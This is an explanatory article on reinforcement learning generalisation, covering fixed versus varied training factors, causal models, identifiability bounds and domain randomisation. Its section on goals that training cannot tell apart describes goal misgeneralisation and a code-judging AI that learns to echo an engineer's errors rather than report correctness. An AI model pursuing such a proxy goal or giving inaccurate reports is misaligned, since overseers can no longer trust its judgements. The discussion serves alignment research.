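# Varied and fixed causal factors in agent training, and the limits of generalisation to new factor values

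## Varied and fixed factors in an agent's training environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent observes an environment, acts on it, and receives a reward that its designers have defined. The environment can be a video game level, a simulated robot arm or a real warehouse. Over many attempts, called episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions.

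For a long time, researchers mostly tested an agent in the same environment where it had trained. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), where researchers normally keep the test examples separate. Policies trained this way do badly when the environment changes slightly, and they often fail when only the random seed that sets it up changes. Researchers usually respond by training the agent in several environments and testing it in a new one without further training there (zero-shot generalisation). How well the agent performs depends a good deal on what varied across the training environments and what stayed fixed.

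### Factors, contexts and a block on a table

A factor is a property of the environment that can take different values and that affects what the agent observes, what its actions do, or what earns reward. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) lists factors including gravity, the weight of a robot's payload, the delay between a motor command and the motion, and lighting. A factor is varied if it takes more than one value across the training environments, and fixed if it has the same value in all of them. Whether a factor is varied or fixed therefore depends on the training set. For example, lighting is varied for a robot that trained at noon and at dusk, but fixed for an identical robot that trained under one lamp.

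Suppose a robotic agent has to set blocks sliding across a table. A block starts to slide when the push reaches friction × mass × 9.8 newtons, where friction is a number for how strongly the table resists, mass is in kilograms, and 9.8 is the acceleration of gravity in metres per second squared. (The example ignores the difference between the force that starts a block and the force that keeps it going.) The agent trains on blocks of 1 to 3 kg, always on the same table, with friction 0.5. Mass is therefore a varied factor and friction a fixed one. The agent reads each block's mass from a scale and learns the rule force = 4.9 × mass, because the required force in every training episode is 0.5 × 9.8 × mass. For a 2 kg block it correctly pushes with 9.8 N.

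Suppose someone replaces the table top and the coefficient of friction becomes 0.8. The same block now needs 0.8 × 2 × 9.8 = 15.68 N, but the agent still pushes with 9.8 N, so the block does not move. On a slicker table, with a coefficient of 0.3, 5.88 N would be enough, and the extra 3.92 N accelerates the block at nearly 2 metres per second squared. The number 4.9 also includes gravity, a second fixed factor, and the learned rule has no separate term for friction or gravity.

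A context is the full list of factor values that defines one environment. Here it is written as a pair such as (2 kg, 0.5), with gravity left out for brevity. The support is the set of values, or combinations of values, that occur in training.

### One decision problem per context

Researchers usually write a single decision problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function R, and a distribution ρ over starting states:

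M = (S, A, T, R, ρ)

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the earlier history.

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to a family of problems. Their motivating case is a website that chooses content and advertisements for its visitors. A visitor's age, location and device influence how he or she responds, and none of them changes during the visit. So each kind of visitor presents the site with a different decision problem, although the pages and the possible moves are the same for all. A contextual MDP is a function that assigns an MDP to every context c in a context space C:

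M(c) = (S, A, Tᶜ, Rᶜ, ρᶜ)

All environments in the family share the same states and actions, while transitions, rewards and starting states may depend on c. Many studies vary only some of these. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023), for instance, varies only the transitions, as does the block example.

One could instead include the context in the state. Hallak and colleagues do not, because no action leads from one context to another, so the result would be a set of disconnected copies of the problem, which makes it harder to generalise between them. Kirk and colleagues do include it, and require that the context stay fixed within an episode. Their version also has an observation function that takes both state and context as input, so it covers factors such as camera angle, which change what the agent sees but not the physics.

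Write c = (c₁, …, cₙ) for the values of n factors and C_train for the set of training contexts. Factor i is varied if cᵢ takes more than one value in C_train, and fixed otherwise. For the block, C_train is a line segment in the plane of mass and friction: all points (m, 0.5) with m between 1 and 3. Ordinary training looks for the policy π with the highest average return (total reward per episode) over that set:

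maximise over π: E[return of π in M(c)], with c drawn from C_train

The test score is the same average over a second set, C_test, and the generalisation gap is the training average minus the test average. Kirk and colleagues advise against judging a policy by the gap alone, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. They also argue that the contextual MDP by itself almost certainly supports no guarantee about new contexts, because its contexts may have nothing useful in common. Any such guarantee requires further assumptions about how contexts relate.

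The definition simplifies by treating a context as constant within an episode. Biedenkapp objects that the context can change during an episode, as when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass or drains its battery through its own actions, and that existing methods ignore such changes.

### What designers know, what they record and what the agent sees

A factor is known if the designers have named it and can set or record it, and unknown otherwise. Both known and unknown factors can be varied or fixed, which gives four cases, and each can occur in the block example.

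| | Varied in training | Fixed in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The mass of the block, which the designers draw from 1 to 3 kg | The friction of the table, which they set to 0.5 and leave there |
| **Unknown** | How the weight is distributed inside each block, which differs from block to block without anyone having thought of it | The wear in the robot's joints, absent in every episode because the arm was new |

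Designers can change a fixed factor they know about, for example by buying a second table, but they cannot do this for one they haven't identified, such as wear in the robot's joints. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) uses joint friction to explain what a context is. Friction is constant over a short run, but it gradually increases in a badly maintained robot, and the controller then has to apply more torque for the same movement.

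Unknown varied factors are common in games with generated levels. In Procgen, a suite of such games from OpenAI, a single number (the seed) determines every detail of a level, and the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full distribution. The levels differ in many ways, but as Benjamins and colleagues point out, the seed carries no information about what the level is like. Seed 17 does not lie between seeds 16 and 18 in any useful sense. Researchers could make the factors known by labelling the levels or exposing the generator's parameters, though Kirk and colleagues expect that to take significant effort.

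Designers may know that a factor matters without having its value on record. Legged robots are affected by ground friction, for example, but Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* that measured coefficients for tiles, gravel or ice are often unavailable or too expensive to obtain. The training data then reflect the effects of friction but don't record its value. With generated levels, by contrast, the seed may be on record for every episode while the factors it determines are unnamed.

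A factor's value may be recorded without being given to the agent. Values that affect the outcome but are not among the agent's inputs are its hidden context. Designers who train a policy in a simulator for use on a physical robot know every parameter of the simulator and could give them all to the policy. The robot may have no instrument to measure the same values, and Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that depends on them may then be of little use.

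A toy example from Biedenkapp shows how much reward an agent can lose when the context is hidden. The context is 0 or 1, the action is 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally frequent, every policy that does not see the context earns 0.5 on average, however long it trains, while a policy that sees it can earn 1. Benjamins and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy can take the context as an input. The proof relies on conflict states, which can arise in two contexts and require a different action in each. The conflict disappears if the ordinary observations already reveal the context.

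Adding the context to an agent's observations helps in some environments but not others. When Benjamins and colleagues did this for a simulated walker trained under varying viscosity, it learned faster and more stably and reached a higher final performance. On a pendulum of varying length, they found no meaningful difference on average.

The block-pushing robot can observe mass with its scale, but it cannot observe friction. This does not hurt its performance during training, because friction is fixed at 0.5 and the robot can account for it with a constant. A friction sensor would hardly have helped, since it would have given the same reading in every episode.

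### Causes and interventions

Causal graphs give a precise way to state what it means for one factor to change while the rest of the world stays as it was. Suppose that the factory paints blocks above 2 kg red and lighter ones blue. Four variables then stand in this relation:

friction → force needed ← mass → colour

An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The graph is based on a structural causal model, which *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines as a set of variables, an equation for each variable, and a probability distribution over outside influences. Each equation computes the variable's value from its direct causes and an outside influence. Here, one equation is force needed = friction × mass × 9.8, and another makes the colour red when the mass exceeds 2 kg.

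An intervention sets a variable, or the mechanism that produces it, from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In the model, this means replacing one equation and keeping the rest. The notation do(X = x) distinguishes this from observing that X has the value x. On the training table, every red block needs more than 9.8 N, so the probability that a block needs more than 9.8 N, given that it is red, is 1. If someone repaints all the blocks red, which is do(colour = red), their masses do not change. With masses spread evenly between 1 and 3 kg, the probability that a block needs more than 9.8 N is then one half.

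Colour is therefore a spurious feature, because it predicts the right action in training without causing it to be right, and that correlation may not hold elsewhere. An invariant relation stays the same in every environment under consideration, so whether a relation counts as invariant depends on which environments are included. The full formula, which includes friction, holds under any change to mass, friction or paint. The rule force = 4.9 × mass is also invariant across all the training environments, but it fails on any table with different friction.

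*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states as a principle that changing one mechanism does not change any of the others. This is an assumption about the world, and a particular intervention can violate it. Oil on the table lowers the friction under the block and may also make the robot's gripper slip. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) allows for such "fat-hand" interventions, which affect several variables at once.

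The same paper represents the properties that distinguish one data set from another as extra nodes, called "context variables", which usually come from outside the system. In these terms, the designers of the block-pushing robot intervened on mass throughout training but never on friction, so the new table top is the first intervention on friction that the agent encounters. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), learning the causes from data is considerably harder when nobody knows which variable an intervention acted on. Designers face a similar difficulty when they don't know which factors differ between their training environments.

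### Four tests of generalisation

A new environment can differ from the training environments in four ways, and an agent's success with one kind of difference is weak evidence that it will succeed with the others. The first three kinds follow the evaluation protocols in the survey by Kirk and colleagues.

The mildest test, called interpolation, uses a new value inside the trained range. If the training blocks weighed 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 kg, the test could use a 2 kg block.

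A new combination of values that the agent has seen separately asks for more. Kirk and colleagues call it combinatorial interpolation and illustrate it with friction and gravity, in arbitrary units. In some training environments friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity is 1; in the others gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction is 1. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is then a new combination of familiar values. (They also describe this region as the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Their own example falls outside that hull, so the description by separately seen values is the safer one.)

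The block example shows why a new combination of factor values can be hard. Suppose the designers add a second, rougher table with friction 0.8, tell the agent which table it is at, and use only 1 kg blocks there. Two rules then fit every training episode equally well. The first multiplies friction by mass, and the second is "4.9 × mass, plus 2.94 N on the rough table". For a 3 kg block on the rough table, the first rule gives the correct force, 23.52 N, while the second gives 17.64 N, which is too little to move the block. If mass had varied on both tables, the second rule would have failed in training.

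Handling a value outside the trained range, such as a 5 kg block, requires extrapolation. The rule force = 4.9 × mass also holds there, but an agent may have learned some other curve that agrees with it only between 1 and 3 kg. Röder and colleagues describe a typical set-up, in which a simulated agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. In training, gravity ranges from 4.9 to 14.7 and string length from 0.15 to 0.45. In the extrapolation test, gravity goes as low as 0.98 or as high as 19.6, and string length goes down to 0.03 or up to 0.6. They also run a mixed test, with one factor outside its trained range and the other inside.

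Interpolation and extrapolation require a factor whose values have an order. Kirk and colleagues distinguish such factors from unordered ones, such as colour schemes or game modes, where no value lies between two others. They judge that difficulty likely increases from interpolation along an ordered factor, to new combinations that involve an unordered factor, to extrapolation along an ordered factor, to an entirely new value of an unordered factor.

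The fourth test changes a factor that was fixed in training. Formally, this is the limiting case of extrapolation. If the range of training masses narrows from 1–3 kg to 1.9–2.1 kg and then to exactly 2 kg, mass becomes a fixed factor, and the agent has no experience of how the outcome responds to it. The effect of mass is then no longer identifiable, meaning that the training data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely, however much data of the same kind is collected. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) analyses training in a single context and therefore starts from assumptions about the structure of the whole context space.

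Benjamins and colleagues ran this test on the pendulum, a standard task that learning algorithms had mastered years before. They trained an agent at the default settings only, then changed one factor at a time to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default. Changing the limits on the starting angle and starting velocity made almost no difference. Changing gravity, the pendulum's length, the maximum speed or the simulator's time step produced poor results at several settings. Performance did not always change gradually. The agent struggled when the maximum speed was below 0.7 times the default, but the difficulty dropped abruptly just above that value. Some of the altered pendulums are harder or even impossible for any policy, so failed generalisation does not explain all of the drop in return. Researchers can measure how much it does explain by training a specialist agent on each altered setting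 and comparing its return with the original agent's, as the same group did in a later experiment with varied pole lengths.

For the block, friction matters because it affects the force needed. The colour of the table top does not affect that force, so a new colour would not affect a robot that measures mass with a scale. It might affect a robot that estimates mass from camera images, since a fixed factor with no bearing on the right action can still change the observations the policy uses to choose its action. Most benchmarks that train in a single context and test in many change only the visuals and keep the underlying task the same. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the protocol.

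## What training leaves undetermined when a fixed factor changes

The block-pushing robot's training table has a friction of 0.5, so the rule force = 4.9 × mass and the full formula, force = 9.8 × friction × mass, give the same number in every episode. More episodes on that table, a larger network or a better learning algorithm will not distinguish between them. Many other rules fit the training data equally well, such as force = 19.6 × friction² × mass, but on a new table with friction 0.8 this rule gives 60% more force than the block needs.

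The same argument applies to any agent. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same observations and rewards, with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does in any of the training environments. A learning algorithm then receives data with the same probabilities in both worlds, so it is equally likely to learn any given policy in either. If the two worlds require different actions in a new environment, whichever policy it learns is wrong in at least one of them.

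What the agent does on the new table therefore depends on assumptions built into the learning algorithm, or on data from elsewhere. Suppose the designers build in the assumptions that force is proportional to friction and that friction on the training table is 0.5. The unknown constant times 0.5 must equal 4.9, so the constant is 9.8, and the agent has learned the correct effect of friction from one table, even though friction never varied. But if the designers wrongly assumed that force is proportional to the square of friction, they would get a constant of 19.6 from the same episodes, and nothing in them would reveal the error. A general preference for simple rules would not help, since 4.9 × mass is simpler than the correct formula.

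Data from a second table with friction 0.8 would rule out both 4.9 × mass and the squared version, but it would not rule out any of the rules that are correct at 0.5 and 0.8 and wrong at 0.3.

Researchers have proposed preparing agents for such changes by varying more factors in training, keeping only the relations that hold across environments, learning the factors separately, inferring hidden factors during use, or planning for the worst case. None of these methods can extract information that the original data don't contain, so each adds data, adds assumptions, or leaves something unknown.

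### Two models of the same patients

How much remains undetermined depends on the case and can sometimes be calculated. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well an observer who has watched an agent in one environment can predict its decisions in another. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, such as the reward. They use the model to describe the agent's behaviour and make no claim about the agent's internal workings.

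They call an agent grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities there for every decision it could take. Write V for all the variables, P_d(V) for their actual distribution when the agent takes decision d, and P̂_d(V) for the distribution in the agent's model. Grounding means that

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d.

This assumption is generous because it gives the agent perfect knowledge of what its decisions lead to in the training environment, so any remaining uncertainty cannot come from too few training episodes.

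Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1 and also affects the disease. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Once the agent has trained, its designers consider using it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds Z at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that predict the same outcomes in training but different outcomes for these new patients. Each cell in the table gives the result of treatment 0, then of treatment 1.

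| Patient type | Z in training | Outcome in training | Z held at 1, model A | Z held at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill / healthy | ill / healthy | ill / healthy |
| 2 | 0 | ill / healthy | ill / ill | healthy / ill |
| 3 | 0 | healthy / ill | ill / healthy | healthy / ill |
| 4 | 1 | healthy / healthy | healthy / healthy | healthy / healthy |
| 5 | 0 | ill / ill | ill / healthy | healthy / ill |
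| **Share healthy** | | **40% / 60%** | **20% / 80%** | **80% / 40%** |

The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, because their blood pressure was already 1. Types 2, 3 and 5 never had a blood pressure of 1 in training, so the two models can assign them any outcome and still fit the records. An agent with model A gives the new patients treatment 1, and an agent with model B gives them treatment 0. The agents behaved identically in training, so the observer cannot tell which one is in use.

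The table also implies a limit on how well the agent itself can do, if A and B are two hospitals it might be working in. Both hospitals would have produced the same training records, so the agent can't use those records to tell which one it is in. If it always gives treatment 1, it does 40 percentage points worse than the best choice in hospital B. If it always gives treatment 0, it does 60 points worse in hospital A. Choosing treatment 1 with probability 0.6 gives the smallest worst-case loss, an average of 24 points in either hospital.

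A factor can vary in training and still leave its effect undetermined, as blood pressure did here. It was 1 for 40% of the training patients and 0 for the rest, but it varied with the hidden type, so no patient of type 2, 3 or 5 had the value 1. If the designers had been able to assign blood pressure at random, as they did with the mass of the blocks, patients of every type would have appeared at both values, and the records would have shown which treatment works better when Z is 1.

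### How far the training data narrow the agent's choice

The observer in the medical example cannot predict the agent's decision, but the records limit how strongly the agent could prefer one treatment. Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, in the new environment and under the agent's own model. If a healthy patient has utility 1 and an ill one 0, the gap could in principle be anywhere from −1 to 1.

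The lowest possible gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 combines the worst case for treatment 1 with the best case for treatment 0. Under treatment 1, the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1 all became healthy, and in the worst case nobody else does, which gives 0.4. Under treatment 0, patients who had blood pressure 1 and became healthy make up 20% of the total. In the best case, the 60% whose blood pressure was 0 all become healthy too, which gives 0.8. The gap is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and model B reaches this bound. The same calculation for treatment 0 over treatment 1 gives 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Since both lower bounds are negative, the agent could prefer either treatment.

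Their first theorem turns this calculation into a general test. When the agent observes nothing before deciding, the observer can rule out a decision d* after the intervention do(Z = z) if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) > P_d*(Z = z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z),

where Y = 1 means that the patient is healthy. On the left is the worst case for d, and on the right the best case for d*. The full theorem also covers utilities between 0 and 1 and agents that observe something first. The test is exact: whenever no decision fails it in this way, there are two models that both fit the training data and disagree about which decision is better.

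The term 1 − P_d*(Z = z) is the share of training cases in which Z had some other value, and the outcomes of those cases after the intervention are undetermined. An agent is therefore easier to predict in a setting that was common in training. Suppose that blood pressure was 1 for 90% of the training patients, and that 70% of all patients had that blood pressure and became healthy under treatment 1, compared with 50% under treatment 0. If everyone's blood pressure were held at 1, treatment 1 would succeed for at least 70% of patients and treatment 0 for at most 60%, so the observer could be sure that the agent would not choose treatment 0.

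As the share of training cases with Z = 1 shrinks towards zero, both lower bounds approach −1. If Z was fixed at a different value throughout training, that share is zero, and the training data place no limit on how the agent will rank its decisions after the change.

Bellot and colleagues also show that the range narrows if the agent is grounded in several environments, some of which already include interventions on the variables in question, because the observer can combine the best available bound from each. If the agent is told only that the mechanism behind blood pressure has changed, and not how, the lower bound is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever happened in training. Data from the new environment can raise some of these bounds. In one variant, the hospital starts to treat older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure 1, and the agent is told this. The lower bounds are then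 −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −1 for the reverse. These bounds are not exact, so the agent may be more predictable than they suggest.

The results also do not require perfect knowledge of the training environment. When the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1, the original bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 loosen to about −0.55 and −0.88. Extra causal assumptions tighten them, such as assuming that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery once some recorded variable is taken into account.

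The bounds cover every model that fits the data, however contrived, without assigning probabilities to the models. A doctor might find it implausible that one drug would reverse the effect of another as model B requires. That would be a good reason to expect treatment 1, but it would come from medical knowledge, not from the agent's record. The bounds apply only to predictions based on behaviour, so an observer who could examine the agent's internal workings might do better.

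### What an agent must know to handle every change

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if an agent copes with changes of every kind, its policy must contain an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility.

A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as "set friction to 0.8", "add 1 kg to the mass" or "swap 0 and 1". A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy in the same environment. The paper's main theorem is that if an agent's regret is at most δ after every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, one can reconstruct from its policies alone an approximate causal graph and approximate probabilities for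 all variables upstream of the utility. The error in those probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and is zero for an agent that always acts optimally.

In the block example, the variables upstream of the utility are friction, mass and the force needed. The paint's colour is also upstream if the robot can see it, because the robot's decision could then depend on it. A robot with almost no regret under every such change would have to encode that friction and mass determine the force, and that mass determines the colour rather than the other way round.

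The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent can handle changes to every variable in the environment, including ones it does not observe.
- Someone tells the agent which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here it would also need if it had to notice the change unaided.
- The agent's decision does not alter any part of the environment that affects the utility. Labelling an image fits this description, and driving a car does not.
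- No single policy is best in every possible environment. Otherwise the agent would not need to know anything about its surroundings.
- The person who reconstructs the model knows the utility function.

Other exceptions require an exact coincidence. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but never its average. An agent that maximises average utility can ignore this variable, so its decisions carry no information about the variable. Such exceptions have probability zero if one draws the environment's parameters at random from any smooth distribution, which is why the theorem holds for "almost all" environments.

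### How to read a causal model off an agent's decisions

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), a short paper from Oregon State University, contains a small example with two binary variables, X and Y. The agent earns 1 if its decision matches Y and 0 otherwise. (The paper gives the utility as "D AND Y", where D is the decision, but its arithmetic fits a reward for matching.) The investigator doesn't know whether X affects Y.

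The investigator first announces the intervention X = 0, and the agent chooses 0. This shows that Y is more often 0 than 1 when X = 0, but not how much more often. To find out, the investigator needs an intervention that makes decision 1 better. Setting Y = 1 does this, because decision 1 then earns 1 and decision 0 earns nothing.

Next the investigator announces mixtures: with probability q the intervention will be X = 0, and otherwise it will be Y = 1. When q is close to 1 the agent still chooses 0, and when q is close to 0 it chooses 1. By trying many values of q, the investigator finds that the agent switches at q = 5/7. At that point both decisions must be equally good. If a is the advantage of decision 0 after X = 0, then

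a × 5/7 = 1 × 2/7, so a = 0.4.

The advantage is the probability that Y is 0 minus the probability that Y is 1. The two probabilities add up to 1, so Y is 0 with probability 0.7 when X is set to 0. The same calculation gives 0.1 when X is set to 1. Because these results differ, X must be a cause of Y.

Larger environments require more rounds of questions. The investigator begins with the direct causes of the utility, uses the results to study their causes, and continues upstream. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that an agent can keep control of the utility in a changing world only if it accounts for how the utility's direct causes affect it, then for what affects those causes, and so on. An agent with some regret may switch decisions a little too early or too late, so each answer becomes a range instead of a number, and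 the error can hide weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and could recover the causal model from the policies of simulated agents.

They also prove the reverse. Someone who has the true causal model can compute the best policy after any such change, for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. If the model's probabilities are slightly off, the regret is at most proportional to the error. Low regret under all these changes therefore carries the same information as an approximate causal model. But that information need not be stored in anything that looks like a causal graph. An enormous lookup table with the right policy for every mixture would also satisfy the theorem.

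### Agents whose actions change their surroundings

The theorem Richens and Everitt proved does not cover most reinforcement learning, because an agent's actions usually change the state it will face next. They expected the result to extend to such cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove an extension of this kind in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Mediation means that an effect runs through something in between, as when a factory robot picks up a tool and then uses it on a product. Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply their results to settings with several agents and to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent makes a sequence of decisions and sees only part of the state.

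The first version of the result, in their short paper, requires the agent to act optimally, whereas Richens and Everitt allow for some regret. The investigator must also know the utility function and which variables are directly connected to the agent's decision. The procedure does not recover the mechanisms of the variables that the decision affects directly. For the factory robot, it might reveal how the product depends on the tool's position, but not how the tool responds when the robot moves its arm. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call the later paper a "partial generalisation".

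A robot working on a new table may not be told that friction has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could plan in that situation. The agent assigns probabilities to combinations of the current state and the possible changes, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. For planning over a limited number of steps, the paper proves that the problem keeps a mathematical structure that standard planning methods rely on. But the agent needs a causal model from the start, because the model specifies the possible changes and their effects.

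### Why the theorem gives no assurance about training

Richens and Everitt write that agents trained for reward across many environments have an incentive to learn a causal model, because they cannot generalise without one. They add that this incentive does not guarantee that the agents will learn one. If the training data do not identify the causal model, an agent cannot learn it from them.

They illustrate the point with ordinary prediction. Suppose a program learns to diagnose a disease from a symptom, and the disease causes the symptom. With enough patients, the program can learn exactly how often the two occur together, but without further assumptions, those frequencies are equally consistent with the symptom causing the disease. If a program made the best possible diagnosis after every intervention on either variable, its diagnoses would show which direction is correct, so no method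 can produce such a program from the frequencies alone. Additional data could make it possible. If the disease becomes more common in a new region and the symptom does too, records of the symptom there are evidence that the disease causes it, even without any diagnoses.

The same reasoning applies to friction. A robot that pushes correctly on every table must encode how friction affects the force needed, and episodes on one table do not contain that information. If a robot trained on one table succeeds on all of them anyway, the missing information must have come from the designers' assumptions, other data, or a bias in the learning algorithm that happened to suit the problem. Richens and Everitt accept that deep learning has such biases and that they may often be enough to find a good policy without explicit causal assumptions. The theorem applies however the agent acquired its policy.

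The theorem also does not cover agents that can handle changes in only a few factors, and designers can usually test only a few. The robot with the rule force = 4.9 × mass has zero regret after any change in mass as long as friction stays at 0.5, but its rule does not include the effect of friction. Richens and Everitt expect that some causal knowledge could still be recovered from an agent that copes with a smaller set of changes, but they do not establish how much. Good results in tests that vary lighting, mass and camera angle therefore do not prove that an agent has a causal model of its environment, or show what it will do when an untested factor changes.

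### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Richens and Everitt take the agent's utility function as given. An agent with a complete and correct causal model could still pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended, if both goals led to the same behaviour in training.

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition that occurs in training. Suppose the robot has to push each block to a mark, and the mark is always at the left edge of the table. The position of the mark is then a fixed factor, and "push the block to the mark" and "push the block to the left edge" reward the same policies. If someone moves the mark to the right, a robot with the second goal will skilfully push the block to the wrong place. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which the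 agent remains competent in the new environment but pursues a goal that makes it do very badly by the designers' standard.

Their lemma concerns training methods that may produce any agent that is optimal under all the training conditions. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that differs sharply from it outside the training conditions, such a method may produce an agent that misgeneralises. An agent that follows the intended goal under the training conditions and the other goal everywhere else is optimal throughout training, so it is among the agents the method may produce.

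Friedl and colleagues mainly ask whether developers can train an AI system to report honestly on things the developers cannot check. In one of their examples, a system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If every label in the training set is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" both earn full reward on every example. The two goals require different answers when the code has errors too subtle for the engineer to find. The fixed factor is the engineer's reliability, which is perfect during training but not when the system is deployed.

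The lemma says only that training may produce the wrong agent. It gives no probability of this happening, and it doesn't apply to a method that reliably favours the intended goal. In practice, learning algorithms prefer some solutions to others, and only experiments can show which goals they favour. The work of Bellot and colleagues also suggests that the damage is limited in familiar settings. In a variant of the medical example, the agent pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health. The lower bounds on the preference gap are then −0.64 and −0.82. If no relation between the two notions is assumed, the bounds are −1, so the observer can predict nothing.

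Flawed labels cause a different problem. Friedl and colleagues prove, under assumptions from Richens and Everitt, that if the system can learn to predict the engineer's mistakes in training, every optimal system will reproduce the engineer's judgement, including the mistakes. To reward correctness instead, the developers would need training examples in which the engineer is wrong and the label is right. They cannot produce those labels for code that nobody on the team can check. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a system's internal workings as one research direction, since their impossibility result covers only training that depends on behaviour.

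## The case for varying more factors

The most direct way to prepare an agent for a change in a fixed factor is to vary that factor during training. Suppose the block-pushing robot can read the friction of each table and trains on tables with friction between 0.3 and 0.8. Rules that happen to work only at 0.5 then fail in almost every episode, so the designers don't need to know the correct formula. Proponents consider this the safest approach because every other method has to assume something about a change the agent has never experienced. Adding a new table in a simulator also takes almost no work.

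### Domain randomisation

The simplest version of the approach is domain randomisation, which has four steps:

1. The designers choose which factors to vary, such as mass, friction and lighting.
2. They choose a range for each factor, such as 0.3 to 0.8 for friction.
3. At the start of each episode, the simulator creates a new context by drawing a value for each of these factors at random from its range.
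4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise average reward over all the episodes.

Step 4 is ordinary training, so the method changes only the data. The simulator usually draws each factor independently of the others. If it also paints the blocks at random, colour no longer predicts mass, and a robot that relies on colour loses reward.

In an early landmark paper, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained neural networks to locate objects on a table using only simulated images, then tested them on real ones. They hoped that with enough variety in the simulator, real images would be just one more variation for the network.

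Each network received a single camera image and estimated the position of one object, such as a cone or a cube. For every training image, the simulator added up to ten distractor objects to the table. It also varied the objects' positions, the lights, and the camera's position, angle and field of view. Random colours, gradients and checker patterns covered the objects, the table, the floor and the robot, with no attempt at realism.

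On 480 real webcam images the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Tobin and colleagues also left out parts of the variation to see which mattered. The table gives the average error on real images, in centimetres.

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
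|---|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Camera not varied | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving out the distractors fixed their number at zero. The detector still found a lone object almost as well as before, but its error quadrupled when other objects were on the table. Varying the camera mattered less, perhaps because the real camera never moved during the test and the simulated one started from roughly the same viewpoint.

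The designers kept one factor, the height of the table, fixed throughout because the detector worked from a single image taken by an uncalibrated camera. The results therefore do not show whether the detector would work with a higher or lower table. The network also only located objects, while conventional motion-planning software moved the arm, so the experiment is evidence about perception and not about learned behaviour.

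### Ranges that widen automatically

Choosing the ranges in step 2 had taken OpenAI's robotics team months of manual tuning. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) replaced this tuning with an algorithm called automatic domain randomisation, which they used to train a five-fingered robot hand in simulation.

The algorithm gives each factor a range of values. At the start, both ends of the range equal a value calibrated on the real robot, so there is only one training environment. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a factor and one end of its range, sets the factor to that end, draws the other factors from their ranges, and measures how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it moves the end outwards by a fixed step if their average is above an upper threshold, or back if the average is below a lower threshold. By the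 end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the mass of the cube from 36 to 158 grams.

The team measured breadth by the average logarithm of the widths of the d ranges:

H = (1/d) × Σ log(bᵢ − aᵢ)

Doubling every range adds log 2, or about 0.69, to H.

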